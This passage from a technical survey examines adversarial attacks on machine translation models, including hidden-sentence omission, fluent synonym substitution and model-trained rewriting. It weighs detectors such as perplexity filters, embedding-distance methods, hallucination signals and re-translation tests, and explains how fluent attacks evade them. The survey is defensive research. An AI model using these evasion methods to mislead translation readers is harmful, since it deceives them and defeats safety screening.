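This condition has the same form as a detector's threshold, except that the attacker applies it when choosing sentences. In the experiments, the search favoured more fluent candidates instead of enforcing a fixed limit.

The test took five short sentences to be hidden and added each one to English news sentences. The first figure in each cell is the attack's success rate and the second is the perplexity of the whole text.

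| Hidden sentence | Marian, into French | Marian, into German | mBART50, into French |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| "it's all fake" | 92% / 95 | 70% / 94 | 78% / 97 |
| "I planted the bomb" | 94% / 113 | 71% / 111 | 78% / 115 |
| "the secret code is HX532" | 53% / 123 | 45% / 112 | 64% / 116 |
| "the revolution will begin at 6pm" | 81% / 98 | 50% / 104 | 76% / 103 |
| "the password is 1234, please do not share it with anyone" | 58% / 96 | 14% / 43 | 58% / 54 |
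| Average | 76% / 105 | 50% / 93 | 71% / 97 |
| Average for Suffix-Dropper | 75% / 194 | 52% / 162 | 71% / 187 |

Suffix-Dropper, an attack from 2020, has the same aim but isn't designed to produce fluent sentences. In this test, the fluent attack has almost the same success rate as Suffix-Dropper and roughly half the perplexity.

Most of the reported successes must be real omissions, although the success criterion alone doesn't guarantee this. Sadrizadeh and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the translation differed by at most five tokens from the translation of the first sentence alone. "It's all fake" is so short that a system could translate it in full and stay within that limit. However, four extra tokens after a 27-token sentence would lower the BLEU score between the two translations to about 0.86, and the measured average for this hidden sentence was 0.96 or higher.

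Longer sentences are harder to hide, as the 14% for the password sentence in German suggests. A separate test with increasingly long parts of one sentence confirmed this. In one printed example, DeepL, a commercial service, left out the second sentence, but a single example doesn't show how often this would happen.

The paper gives no perplexity for clean text and tests no detector, so its figures do not show how many of these texts a perplexity filter would catch. A filter with a sliding window might do better than one that scores the whole text, because the attack keeps the average perplexity low and any oddity lies where the two sentences meet. But ordinary text often changes subject between sentences, so a sliding window would also flag many harmless posts. An attacker could also limit the perplexity of each window instead of the average.

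### How much the scores overlap

An invented example shows how lower average perplexity affects a detector. Suppose the logarithm of perplexity in clean text follows a bell curve with a mean of 4.0 and a standard deviation of 0.6. For a false-alarm rate of 1%, the threshold must be 2.33 standard deviations above the mean, at 4.0 + 2.33 × 0.6 ≈ 5.4. Suppose also that the mean is 5.8 for texts with nonsense triggers and 4.1 for fluent adversarial texts, both with the same spread as clean text.

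| Kind of text | Mean log-perplexity | Perplexity at the mean | Share above 5.4 | AUROC against clean text |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Clean | 4.0 | 55 | 1% | – |
| Nonsense trigger | 5.8 | 330 | 75% | 0.98 |
| Fluent adversarial | 4.1 | 60 | 1.5% | 0.55 |

The detector catches three quarters of the nonsense triggers but hardly any of the fluent texts. The threshold has to drop to 4.1 for the detector to catch half of the fluent texts, and at that level it also flags 43% of clean texts.

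Detection is even harder if the attacker sets a strict upper limit on perplexity, as Raina and Gales did with a cap of 1.5 times the dataset average. In this example, clean text has an average perplexity of about 65, which is higher than 55 because a few very odd texts pull it up. The cap is therefore about 98, and its logarithm is 4.59. About 16% of clean texts exceed the cap, but no altered text does. If attacker and defender use the same language model, a detector has to accept false alarms on at least 16% of clean texts before it can catch any altered text.

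### Synonyms that do not fit

Besides the cap, Raina and Gales replaced words only with synonyms from a thesaurus, limited the share of words that could change, and required that a classifier assign the source the same sentiment before and after the changes. They left out character edits because spelling and grammar checks find them easily. Human readers who compared the originals with the altered versions found the source's sentiment unchanged in every English pair, 98% of the Russian pairs and 96% of the German pairs.

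Their annotators' near-chance accuracy of 49% to 54% is hard to square with the gender errors in the printed German and Russian examples.

In the German football report, a late goal settled the match ("sorgte … für die Entscheidung"). The attack replaced "Entscheidung" with "Beschluss" but kept the article "die", which should have become "den" because "Beschluss" is masculine. "Beschluss" is also the wrong word here, since it means a formal resolution, such as one a committee might pass. In the same sentence, the attack changed "unglücklich" (unluckily) to "deplorabel", which most Germans would find very odd in a football report.

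The Russian example is a sentence about the treaty that settled the dispute over Macedonia's name. The attack changed "Данный договор" (this treaty) to "Данный сделка" (this deal). "Сделка" is feminine, so the first word should be "Данная".

These sentences stayed below the perplexity cap partly because it applies to the average over the whole sentence, so a wrong ending in a long sentence has little effect. The cap is also the same for every sentence, however predictable the original was, so a sentence that starts at half the average perplexity can triple its perplexity and still pass.

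The annotators may have missed the errors because they also had Google Translate's English versions of these texts. English has no gender agreement between articles and nouns, so a correct translation of "für die Beschluss" does not show the error. The attacked system's translation of the Russian example begins "The deal should not only resolve", which is good English. The paper does not report how well the three annotators could read German or Russian.

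The English results do not have this problem, but they come from only 100 texts per translation model. If each text counts as one independent judgment, the margin of error is about ten percentage points, so careful readers could do somewhat better than chance without the test detecting it.

The attack in the Russian example also changed the meaning of the source, which no fluency check would reveal. The original says that the treaty should open Skopje's path into NATO and the EU. The altered text says "во благо НАТО", which means "for the good of NATO", so the English translation has Skopje "benefit NATO and the EU". The translation's positive score rose from 21% to 48%, but at least part of the increase came from correctly translating the altered source, which is not a translation failure by the criterion of Michel and colleagues.

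These examples suggest that grammar checks are more useful in languages with gender and case than in English, because a substituted noun has to agree with the words around it. The checks have this advantage only against attackers who use a plain thesaurus, because a modern language model can correct the endings after each substitution.

### Rewrites with fewer errors than the originals

The clearest evidence that a language model can produce clean but hard-to-translate text comes from research on making test sets harder, not from an attack. Existing test sets for machine translation have become too easy. In *Generating Adversarial Texts for Machine Translation via GRPO*, Zogaj, Hütteneder and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model, Llama-3.1-8B, to rewrite English texts from the WMT competitions so that they would be harder to translate.

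GRPO (group relative policy optimization) is a training method in which the model writes several versions of each text and learns to prefer those with higher scores. Here the score mainly rewarded a drop in expected translation quality, but also similar length, similar meaning and correct grammar. One of the grammar scores used in training came from LanguageTool, a widely used grammar checker that a defender might also use to look for suspicious texts.

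| Measure, on texts from WMT25 | Original | Rewritten |
|---|---:|---:|
| Predicted translation quality (COMET, into Italian, 0 to 1) | 0.63 | 0.48 |
| Grammar errors per text, counted by LanguageTool | 3.45 | 1.36 |
| Naturalness, rated by a language model (0 to 100) | 82.0 | 87.2 |
| Naturalness, rated by people (1 to 100) | 67.1 | 60.0 |
| Grammaticality, rated by people (1 to 100) | 69.8 | 67.1 |
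| Translation quality, rated by people (into German, 1 to 100) | 56.5 | 41.3 |

The COMET scores here come from CometKiwi, which predicts translation quality without a reference translation. They are somewhat circular, because the rewriting model was trained on the same score and the same two translation systems. The human ratings are better evidence. Ten native German speakers with good English rated 50 texts in three versions each, without knowing which version was which. The translations were into German, which was not used in the training, and they still got clearly worse.

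The rewritten texts contain fewer grammatical errors than the originals, so a detector that flags texts with many errors would tend to flag the originals instead. The difference is unusually large in this set, whose original texts contain many errors. On WMT24, the average fell only from 1.05 to 0.78 errors per text, while the COMET score dropped from 0.74 to 0.54.

People rated the rewritten texts as less natural by 7.1 points on average, which gives a detector only a weak signal. Suppose the ratings of individual texts have a standard deviation of 20 points around each average. A detector that matched the human ratings exactly would have an AUROC of about 0.60. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, it would catch between 2% and 3% of the rewritten texts.

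A real detector would probably do worse, because it would need an automatic substitute for human ratings. The study's language-model judge rated the rewritten texts as more natural than the originals, the opposite of the human ratings. Zogaj and colleagues warn against treating the model's scores as estimates of human judgment.

Such a detector would also fail to single out the texts that do the most harm. Among the rewritten texts, translation quality did not correlate significantly with naturalness (0.20) or grammaticality (0.17), though a modest correlation could have gone undetected with only 50 texts. In the original texts, grammaticality and translation quality were clearly correlated (0.48), so the rewriting appears to have weakened a connection that a defender could otherwise use.

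Another possible trace appears only across many texts. The rewriting model often repeated certain idioms. "Real deal" and "dead set" each appeared 27 times in its output and "low key" 28 times, though none of them was among the most frequent word pairs in the originals. When trained for too long, the model degenerated and repeated "high-five" over and over. A platform that receives hundreds of reviews from one source could look for such repetition, although Zogaj and colleagues did not test this as a way of detecting manipulation.

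The study does not show that a model can produce these effects while preserving the meaning. The score only required a similarity of at least 0.70 between the sentence embeddings of the two versions and did not reward higher similarity. In one example, an attempt "to flog poshness to the little people" became a "shot at slumming it with the common folk". This changes the meaning from selling luxury to ordinary people to joining them, so the rewrite is not strictly an adversarial version of the original.

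This matters less in practice than in the laboratory. Researchers need an original text to measure what an attack has changed, but someone who writes a misleading product review from scratch has no original to preserve, and a defender has none to compare the review with.

### Low perplexity does not mean natural text

Related work shows that perplexity can miss oddities that people notice. In *Augmenting Text to Increase Translation Difficulty*, Kalikman, Sukup and colleagues (2026) also tried to build harder test sets, but they replaced individual tokens instead of training a model to rewrite whole texts. One version of their method, ATO-TwoPhase, first makes a text hard to translate and then lowers its perplexity. The altered texts had an average perplexity of 68.5, compared with 69.3 for the originals, so a perplexity filter would have had almost no basis for telling the two groups apart.

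Human readers had no such difficulty. On a scale from 1 to 5, their average ratings fell from 4.0 to 2.4 for grammaticality and from 4.4 to 2.8 for how plausible the text would be online. A second version, ATO-Direct, replaces only whole words. Its texts had a much higher perplexity (224.9) than the first version's, yet people rated them as more grammatical (2.9).

One of the altered texts says that certain methods "will not mince to people" who already have type 1 diabetes. The translation system NLLB translated this into German as saying that the methods are not helpful to these people. A reader of the English would notice that "mince" makes no sense there, but the German reader gets a smooth sentence with an invented meaning and has no reason to be suspicious.

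A better measure of naturalness than perplexity would therefore catch some texts that perplexity misses, though how many depends on the attack. The texts of Kalikman and colleagues have flaws that such a measure could find, but even human readers judged those of Zogaj and colleagues almost as grammatical as the originals.

Kalikman and colleagues also tested newer, stronger translation systems. Average quality, measured by the automatic score xCOMET on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by 0.13 for NLLB, by 0.09 for TranslateGemma and by 0.11 for Gemini 3 Flash, a general-purpose language model. But the altered texts often meant something completely different from the originals. For example, a report about the Iraq Study Group became a sentence about an odd old man who insulted Marta at the market. The drops therefore show that the new texts are harder to translate, not that a small edit makes these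 systems mistranslate a given message.

### Tests on commercial services

Most of these experiments used open models that researchers can run themselves, but Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) tested the public translation services of Google, Alibaba and Baidu in *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs*. They designed their attack, TDOA, for classifiers and then extended it to translation. It replaces words with synonyms and needs only one request per sentence to the target service. They also ran TransFool, a useful comparison because its objective includes fluency.

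The table gives the relative loss of BLEU, the quantity d from the criterion of Michel and colleagues.

| Service and target language | TDOA, one version | TDOA, five versions | TransFool |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Google, French | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| Google, Chinese | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Alibaba, French | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.24 |
| Alibaba, Chinese | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Baidu, French | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.23 |
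| Baidu, Chinese | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.54 |

All three services were vulnerable, and translations into Chinese degraded more than those into French. The embedding similarity between the original and altered sources was 0.86 to 0.88 for TDOA and 0.81 to 0.84 for TransFool.

The losses probably overstate the number of real errors. If a synonym replaces a word in the source, a correct translation may also use a different word, which lowers its overlap with the reference. Wang and colleagues did not measure the fluency of the altered sentences in this test either, so we don't know how many of the damaging ones a native speaker would accept as normal English. The results show that deployed services were still sensitive to small changes of wording in 2025, but not how the same services would perform in late 2026.

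A defender could have a language model paraphrase a suspicious source instead of flagging it, to try to remove the harmful wording. Wang and colleagues tested this on classification tasks, with GPT-4o as the paraphraser. TDOA's success rate against GPT-4.1 fell from 50.3% to 36.0% on messages sorted by emotion, but only from 50.8% to 44.3% on film reviews. Paraphrasing has a further drawback in translation, because any change it makes to the meaning ends up in the translated text.

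### Sentences with nothing wrong in them

Sentinel is a source check that does not depend on fluency. It is a model trained on human ratings of translations to predict, from the source text alone, how well systems will translate that text. Lower scores mean harder texts. Both of the 2026 studies used it. When Zogaj and colleagues rewrote the texts, the average Sentinel score fell from −0.54 to −1.21 on WMT24 and from −1.56 to −1.95 on WMT25.

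Sentinel would also be a poor detector of manipulation, because the unaltered texts from WMT25 have a lower average score than the rewritten ones from WMT24. A threshold low enough to avoid flagging typical WMT25 texts would miss the average rewritten text from WMT24. Sentinel estimates difficulty, and many unmanipulated texts are difficult. Its estimates can also be wrong. When Zogaj and colleagues trained a rewriting model to lower the Sentinel score, the model learned to write very long sentences. The score fell to −2.01, but the predicted quality of the translations rose slightly, from 0.63 to 0.66.

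The hardest case for any source check is a legitimate sentence that the system mistranslates, such as the Arabic greeting of 2017. An attacker can find and use such a sentence without altering it. Researchers already search large collections of web text for sentences that systems translate badly. Kalikman and colleagues consider this a limited way to build test sets because naturally difficult text is scarce. That scarcity is less of an obstacle for an attacker, who may need only one sentence rather than the hundreds a test set needs.

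If the attacker chooses among ordinary sentences purely by how the system translates them, and mistranslation is unrelated to perplexity, then the chosen sentences have the same perplexity distribution as the others. The AUROC is then 0.5, and the detection rate equals the false-alarm rate at every threshold. In practice, badly translated sentences may be slightly less predictable than average, which would raise the AUROC a little. But the same would be true of mistranslated sentences written by honest people. If two people post the same greeting, one innocently and the other because she knows how the system will translate it into Hebrew, a source check has to give both posts the same score.

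## Detection from the model's internal signals

A translation model's internal values, such as the encoder's vectors and the decoder's token probabilities, depend on both the model and the sentence. A text can therefore pass every check on the source and still put a particular model into an unusual state.

Researchers have tested detection from internal signals on deliberate attacks against text classifiers, mostly by checking whether an altered text's vectors lie far from those of clean texts. Research on translation has focused on accidental failures and on signals from the decoder. No published study appears to test either approach on adversarial translation inputs, so defenders have to judge how far the existing results apply.

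### Distance from clean text

To measure how unusual a text's vectors are, a defender first runs many clean texts through the model and records one vector h for each, for instance the average of the encoder's vectors. From these the defender calculates the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ, which describes how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together. The squared Mahalanobis distance of a new text is then

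D²(h) = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

A large value means that the text differs from the average in a way that clean texts rarely do.

Suppose the encoder returned only two numbers per text. On clean text, each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.8, so they usually rise and fall together. Two new texts have the values (1.5, 1.5) and (1.5, −1.5). None of these values is unusual on its own, and both texts are equally far from the mean in ordinary distance. But the squared Mahalanobis distance, D², accounts for the correlation, and it is 2.5 for the first text and 22.5 for the second. If the clean values follow a two-dimensional normal distribution, only 1% of clean texts have a D² above 9.2, so a threshold there flags only the second text.

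Real vectors have hundreds of numbers, which makes Σ hard to estimate. Clean texts hardly vary in some directions, and inverting Σ magnifies tiny errors there. A few odd texts among the clean ones can also distort the mean and covariance. *Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (Yoo, Jang and colleagues, 2022) addresses both problems with robust density estimation. The method first compresses each vector from 768 numbers to 100 that capture most of the variation. It then searches for the most tightly clustered subset containing slightly more than half of the clean texts, and estimates the mean and covariance from that subset alone. It fits a separate distribution for each class, flags texts with a low likelihood, and requires no examples of attacks.

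Yoo and colleagues tested it on classifiers built from the language models BERT and RoBERTa, against four attacks that replace words. The table shows some of the BERT results. Each cell gives the detection rate at a false-alarm rate of 10%, followed by the AUROC. "Word frequency" is the substitution detector of Mozes and colleagues, and "plain density" uses the same kind of distribution without the two corrections.

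| Texts and attack | Perplexity | Word frequency | Plain density | Robust density |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| IMDB reviews, TextFooler | 49% / 0.77 | 85% / 0.87 | 86% / 0.95 | 97% / 0.98 |
| IMDB reviews, TextFooler with stricter similarity | 25% / 0.68 | 73% / 0.78 | 88% / 0.95 | 99% / 0.99 |
| AG News, BAE | 31% / 0.73 | 64% / 0.71 | 73% / 0.93 | 97% / 0.97 |
| SST-2 reviews, PWWS | 29% / 0.73 | 80% / 0.87 | 23% / 0.78 | 54% / 0.87 |
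| SST-2 reviews, BAE | 22% / 0.67 | 35% / 0.60 | 33% / 0.77 | 48% / 0.81 |

Robust density estimation had the highest AUROC in 29 of 30 combinations of dataset, attack and model. Its advantage was largest against attacks with less conspicuous substitutes, where perplexity was of little use.

The results for SST-2 are much weaker. Its reviews have a median length of 16 words, compared with 161 for IMDB. Since translation systems often receive a single sentence or a short post, SST-2 is probably the better guide to what a defender could expect.

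Detection is also easier in classifiers because training pulls texts with the same label together. An attack that stops as soon as the label changes may leave its text near the boundary between two groups. A translation encoder has no such groups because it has no labels, so the detector would have to fit a single distribution to very varied text.

### The same distance in a translation model

Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, did fit such a distribution to a translation model, though to detect unfamiliar subjects and styles rather than attacks. They trained an English–French system on WMT data and averaged its encoder vectors for 100,000 sentences. They also tried a relative version of the distance:

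relative distance = D² from the training text − D² from general web text

The subtraction helps because some sentences are far from text of every kind. The table gives the AUROC for separating text like the training data from other kinds of text. The last column uses the perplexity of the translation, which is higher when the decoder assigned its output a lower probability per token.

| Kind of text | Mahalanobis distance | Relative distance | Perplexity of the translation |
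|---|---:|---:|---:|
| News test set from 2014 | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| Law | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Medicine | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.36 |
| Koran | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.66 |
| Information technology | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.34 |
| Film subtitles | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.36 |
| Reddit comments | 0.67 | 0.94 | 0.63 |

An AUROC of 0.34 means that the model was usually more confident when translating texts about information technology than when translating texts like those it was trained on. The encoder vectors identified unfamiliar input much better, except for legal texts, which share much of their vocabulary with the training data.

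These results only partly support using the method to detect manipulation. A defender who fits the distribution to news will flag many benign Reddit comments, so the clean sample has to come from the traffic the system handles. A fluent adversarial sentence can also keep the subject and vocabulary of ordinary traffic, and the experiment does not show that such a sentence would lie far from ordinary ones.

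### Neighbours and residue

Instead of fitting one distribution to all clean texts, a detector can examine the immediate surroundings of each text. Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) measures how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance. If points lie along a line, doubling the radius around one of them doubles the number of neighbours, and on a plane it quadruples the number. LID estimates the exponent of this growth from the distances r₁ to rₖ to the k nearest neighbours:

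LID = −1 / { (1/k) × [ln(r₁/rₖ) + ln(r₂/rₖ) + … + ln(rₖ/rₖ)] }

Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) is high when the nearest neighbour is hardly closer than the others. With four neighbours at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4, LID is about 1.7, and with distances 3.4, 3.6, 3.8 and 4, it is about 12.5. *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2018) proposed this measure for detecting adversarial examples, originally in images.

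*Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples Based on Distributional Characteristics of Data Representations* (Liu, Dras and Zhang, 2022) applied LID to text. The detector calculates LID at each of BERT's 12 layers, and a simple classifier is trained on the 12 values. The paper's second detector, MDRE, uses four language models. In each model it measures the distance from a text to the nearest training example with the same predicted label, and a classifier combines the four distances. Both detectors need examples of attacks for training. The table shows their accuracy, where guessing gives 50%.

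| Texts and attack | LID | MDRE | Word frequency |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| IMDB, changed characters | 91% | 92% | – |
| IMDB, replaced words | 84% | 76% | 80% |
| IMDB, paraphrases | 91% | 95% | – |
| MultiNLI, changed characters | 73% | 70% | – |
| MultiNLI, replaced words | 58% | 63% | 61% |
| MultiNLI, paraphrases | 61% | 68% | – |

MultiNLI is a dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another. Its examples average 34 words, compared with 262 for the IMDB reviews. The accuracies again fall sharply on the shorter texts, but the MultiNLI test examples also came from different sources than the training examples, which made the task harder.

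The paraphrase results are weaker evidence that fluent manipulation can be detected than they appear, because the attack made its paraphrases by translating texts into other languages and back, while the clean half of the test used the original texts. A detector could therefore have scored well by recognising machine-translated text, whether or not it was harmful. A language model's scores did no better than guessing (47% to 50%), but this was not a fair test of perplexity because Liu and colleagues multiplied word probabilities without correcting for length.

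Later work on language models suggests that the choice of points matters. *Geometry-Guided Adversarial Prompt Detection via Curvature and Local Intrinsic Dimension* (2025) found that treating every word as a separate point and averaging the LID values was ineffective for detecting adversarial prompts.

Raina and Gales (2022), in *Residue-Based Natural Language Adversarial Attack Detection*, looked for a more specific trace of an attack. A classifier's output layer uses only a few directions in the space of encoder vectors, those along which texts vary most. An attack has to move a text's vector along these directions to change the classifier's output. Raina and Gales argued that replacing words also moves the vector along directions the output layer barely uses, and they called this side effect residue. In their classifier of Twitter messages, the most useful directions for detection were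 roughly the fifth to the tenth, ranked by how much clean texts vary along them.

The detector multiplies each number in the vector by a learned weight, sums the results, adds a learned constant, and converts the total into a probability that someone has altered the text. For a vector of 768 numbers, it has 769 learned values.

Raina and Gales scored detectors by F1, which combines the detection rate with the share of flagged texts that are manipulated. When half the texts are manipulated, a detector that flags every text scores 0.67.

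| Detector | F1 across five tasks |
|---|---:|
| Residue | 0.80 to 0.99 |
| Word frequency | 0.76 to 0.91 |
| Classifier's uncertainty | 0.75 to 0.90 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.75 to 0.78 |
| Perplexity | 0.67 to 0.69 |

So perplexity was almost useless in this test. The residue detector also worked against an attack absent from its training data. Trained on replaced words, it scored 0.81 on Twitter messages with three added words, compared with 0.84 on messages with replaced words.

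The argument for residue assumes that an attacker can only swap whole words, and even the closest synonym moves the vectors by a sizeable amount. When Raina and Gales shifted the word embeddings directly by tiny amounts, which nobody can do by typing, F1 fell to 0.67. Translation systems also take text as input, so the idea might transfer to them.

However, the attacks in the main test replaced up to 40 words in AG News texts, whose median length is only 44 words according to Yoo and colleagues. Reducing the number of replaced words in the Twitter messages from six to three lowered F1 only from 0.84 to 0.80, but a single changed word in a long sentence may leave a much weaker signal. A sentence that the attacker found rather than altered contains no replaced words.

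### Confidence, dropout and attention

A translation model also produces signals that a classifier doesn't, because it builds its output in many steps and uses the source at each one. *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack* (Guerreiro, Voita and Martins, 2022) compared several of these signals as detectors of hallucinations, which are translated content with no basis in the source. In one example, a German sentence about moving into a room and enjoying the view became "The staff were very friendly and helpful."

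The main signals were:

- **Output log-probability.** This is the average of ln P(yₖ | y₁, …, yₖ₋₁, X) over all tokens of the translation. A low value means that the model was unsure of its choices.
- **Dropout disagreement.** Dropout randomly switches off parts of the network. The detector translates the source ten times with dropout on and measures how similar the results are to the original translation. Low similarity is suspicious.
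- **Attention that ignores the source.** At each step, the decoder distributes attention weights over the source tokens. The detector adds up the weights that each source word receives during the whole translation and reports the share of words with a total below 0.2.

A further attention signal measured how much weight fell on the marker at the end of the source.

Guerreiro and colleagues applied these detectors and several others to about 1.3 million German sentences that a small model had translated into English. They selected 3,415 translations that at least one method had flagged as suspicious and had professional translators assess them. Of these, 294 were hallucinations, 1,073 contained less severe errors and 2,048 were correct.

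Output log-probability found the most hallucinations of any method that works without a reference translation, and roughly as many as COMET, a quality score that needs one. Checking for attention that ignores the source came second, but nearly all the hallucinations it found also had a low log-probability. Dropout disagreement did fairly well. The end-marker signal failed because almost all the translations it flagged were correct.

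Low log-probability, the best signal, still raised many false alarms. In a follow-up test, 33% of 200 translations flagged this way were correct. Guerreiro and colleagues generated ten new translations with dropout for each flagged one and replaced it with the highest-scoring of the ten, using a quality estimation model for the scores. This raised the correct share to 85%. Slightly disturbing the model was therefore enough to remove most hallucinations.

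*Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation* (Dale, Voita and colleagues, 2022) used the same data to test a more direct measure of how much the source contributed. The measure, ALTI+, traces each output token back through the network's layers and estimates how much of it came from the source rather than from the translation so far.

| Signal | AUROC, all hallucinations | AUROC, translations fully detached from the source |
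|---|---:|---:|
| Output log-probability | 0.830 | 0.935 |
| Source contribution | 0.849 | 0.987 |

At a threshold that caught 90% of the fully detached translations, 67% of the items flagged by source contribution were of this type, compared with 31% for log-probability. For all hallucinations together, the corresponding figures were only 12.5% and 13.9%, although about 9% of the collection were hallucinations to begin with. (A comparison of the meanings of source and translation, which needs an additional model, reached an AUROC of 0.917.)

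All these figures come from a single German–English model. Dale, Voita and colleagues (2023) extended the comparison to 18 translation directions in *HalOmi* and found that conclusions from one language pair largely did not hold across them. The ranking of the signals is therefore uncertain for other languages, even without an attacker.

### Why confident mistranslations get through

Most attackers want to change words, omit them or shift the tone. These changes are closer to the less severe errors in the German–English collection than to hallucinations. Dale and colleagues found that the scores of these less severe errors were distributed much like those of correct translations, for both output log-probability and source contribution.

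A detector that relies on the model's probabilities can miss an attack, partly because a high probability doesn't mean a translation is correct. If the model has learned to associate a source phrase with the wrong meaning, it can assign the wrong word a high probability. An attacker who searches for source text that raises the probability of a chosen wrong translation also shifts the detector's score toward "safe".

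As with the perplexity of a source text, averaging can hide a single bad token. Suppose the model gives 19 tokens of a 20-token translation a probability of 0.8 and the wrong one a probability of 0.1. The average log-probability is −0.33. Now suppose four of the 20 tokens in a correct translation are words with good synonyms, so the model gives each of them a probability of only 0.4 and the other 16 a probability of 0.8. The average is −0.36, so a detector would rank the correct translation as more suspicious. Using the lowest single probability would catch the wrong token, but it would also flag unmanipulated texts that contain a rare name.

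Omissions are even harder to detect with this signal because it scores only the tokens the model produced. If the model skips a sentence and translates the rest fluently, every token in the output can have a high probability.

Dropout disagreement has a similar weakness. If the model has firmly learned an error, all ten versions may repeat it. If only one of them corrects a single word, the average similarity barely changes.

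Attention could be more useful against omissions. If an attacker hides a 12-word sentence in a 30-word source and the decoder pays almost no attention to those words, at least 40% of the source words fall below the limit. Some of the translations this signal flagged in the German–English study were omissions. But attention offers little help in detecting a mistranslated word, since the decoder may attend to the right source word and still translate it wrongly. Guerreiro and colleagues also caution that attention weights do not reliably show what a model based its output on.

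In speech recognition, *Detecting Adversarial Examples for Speech Recognition via Uncertainty Quantification* (2020) compared 1,000 manipulated recordings with 1,000 clean ones and found that the models were generally less certain about the manipulated ones. The most stable signal was entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible outputs. The result may not carry over to text because audio, unlike text, can be changed by amounts too small to notice.

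### Untested on attacks, and out of reach for many users

Translation research has come close to the missing experiment. *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection* (2023) artificially altered source texts, studied how source tokens contributed to the resulting hallucinations, and used the findings to detect natural hallucinations. A defender against attacks needs to detect the deliberate alterations instead. *Machine Translation Models Stand Strong in the Face of Adversarial Attacks* (2023) mentions anomaly detection only as a possible benefit of its attack research.

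Work on language models has not yet filled the gap. *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals* (2026) argues that output probabilities can fail to separate confident errors from reliable knowledge, and uses attention instead. *MultiHaluDet* (2026) reports strong signals in the hidden layers across very different languages. Both study language models in general rather than translation under attack. *Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?* (2025) covers translation, but its language models judge the finished text without access to the translator's internal values.

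The older methods also need adapting for language models. Most of these models have no separate encoder, so a defender has to choose which layer and tokens to use to compute the distance. Their attention is spread over the instruction, the source and the translation so far, which makes "ignoring the source" harder to define.

Access to the model's internal states is another obstacle. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that monitoring them suits in-house teams better than outside validators.

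| Signal | What the defender needs | What the tests covered |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance and robust density | The model's vectors and a sample of clean text | Attacks on classifiers; for Mahalanobis distance, also unfamiliar subjects in translation |
| LID and residue | The model's vectors and examples of attacks | Attacks on classifiers; for residue, also on a system that grades spoken English |
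| Output log-probability | The probability of each output token | Accidental translation failures |
| Dropout disagreement | Control over the running model, and ten extra translations | Accidental translation failures |
| Attention and source contribution | The attention weights or the values in every layer | Accidental translation failures |

Commercial translation services usually return only the translated text, so their users cannot obtain any of the signals in the table. Some language model providers also return token probabilities, so log-probability is the signal an outsider is most likely to obtain.

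A user without this access could run the same source text through an open translation model and examine that model's internal values. The attacks of Sadrizadeh and colleagues often worked on models other than the one they were developed on, so unusual values in the open model might be a useful warning. But a sentence that misleads only the commercial system could produce normal values in the open model.

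## Translating back and re-translating altered sources

Anyone who can request translations from a service can run two further tests without access to the model. In re-translation, the defender changes the source slightly and checks that the translation changes only slightly. In round-trip translation, the defender translates the output back into the source language and compares the result with the original text. Both tests measure inconsistency rather than error, so they can miss a mistake that the system makes every time, and they can flag two correct translations that happen to differ.

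### Changing one word and comparing structures

Software engineers developed re-translation to find faults in translation programs without paying people to write correct translations. The best-known version is structure-invariant testing, by He, Meister and Su (2019), in *Structure-Invariant Testing for Machine Translation*. It assumes that sentences which differ in one word should have translations with the same grammatical structure. It has four steps:

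1. Replace one noun or adjective in the source with another word of the same part of speech. The language model BERT proposes words that fit the context. Do the same for the other nouns and adjectives, which gives a set of variants.
2. Translate the original and all the variants.
3. Parse each translation, which means working out how its words depend on one another (subject, object, modifier and so on).
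4. Measure the distance between the original's translation and each variant's. If any distance exceeds a threshold, report the sentence together with its farthest variants.

The distance is the sum of the differences in how often each type of relation occurs. If one translation has one subject, one object and two modifiers, and the other has two subjects, no object and one modifier, the distance is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3.

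For example, Google Translate correctly turned "I live on campus with smart people" into Chinese, and its translation of the version with "cute people" had the same structure. With "tall people", the Chinese meant "I live on campus, I am tall". The change in structure exposed the error without anyone having to know the right translation.

He and colleagues ran the method on 200 English sentences from CNN articles, translated into Chinese. At a low threshold, it flagged about 92 sentences for Google and 100 for Bing. They checked these by hand and found an error in the translation of either the original or its farthest variant in 69.5% of cases for Google and 70% for Bing. A high threshold raised the figure for Bing to 86% but flagged fewer sentences. Comparing the translations as plain strings of characters was less precise, at 55.0% and 58.8%. The errors occurred in the 2019 services without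 any attack. They checked only the flagged sentences, so the study gives no detection rate.

Later methods keep the basic idea but compare other properties. *Machine Translation Testing via Syntactic Tree Pruning* (2024) lists several, including SemMT, which compares logical relations and quantifiers, and TransRepair, which also tries to repair the inconsistencies it finds. Some backdoor defences measure how much the translation changes when one source word changes.

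### From testing software to screening messages

A developer testing software can use an error found in any sentence, including one the test generated, but a defender screening incoming messages only needs to know whether the original sentence was mistranslated. The published precision is therefore higher than a defender should expect in live use. The reports for Google contained 55 distinct errors in translations of original sentences, and those for Bing contained 60. Even if each error was in a different sentence, only about 60% of the flagged originals were mistranslated.

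In one published example, Google correctly translated "But even so, they remain bastions of privilege" into Chinese. When the test replaced "bastions" with "prisoners", Google's translation meant "prisoners' privilege". Finding this error is a success for a software tester, but a live filter would raise a false alarm about the correct translation of the original sentence.

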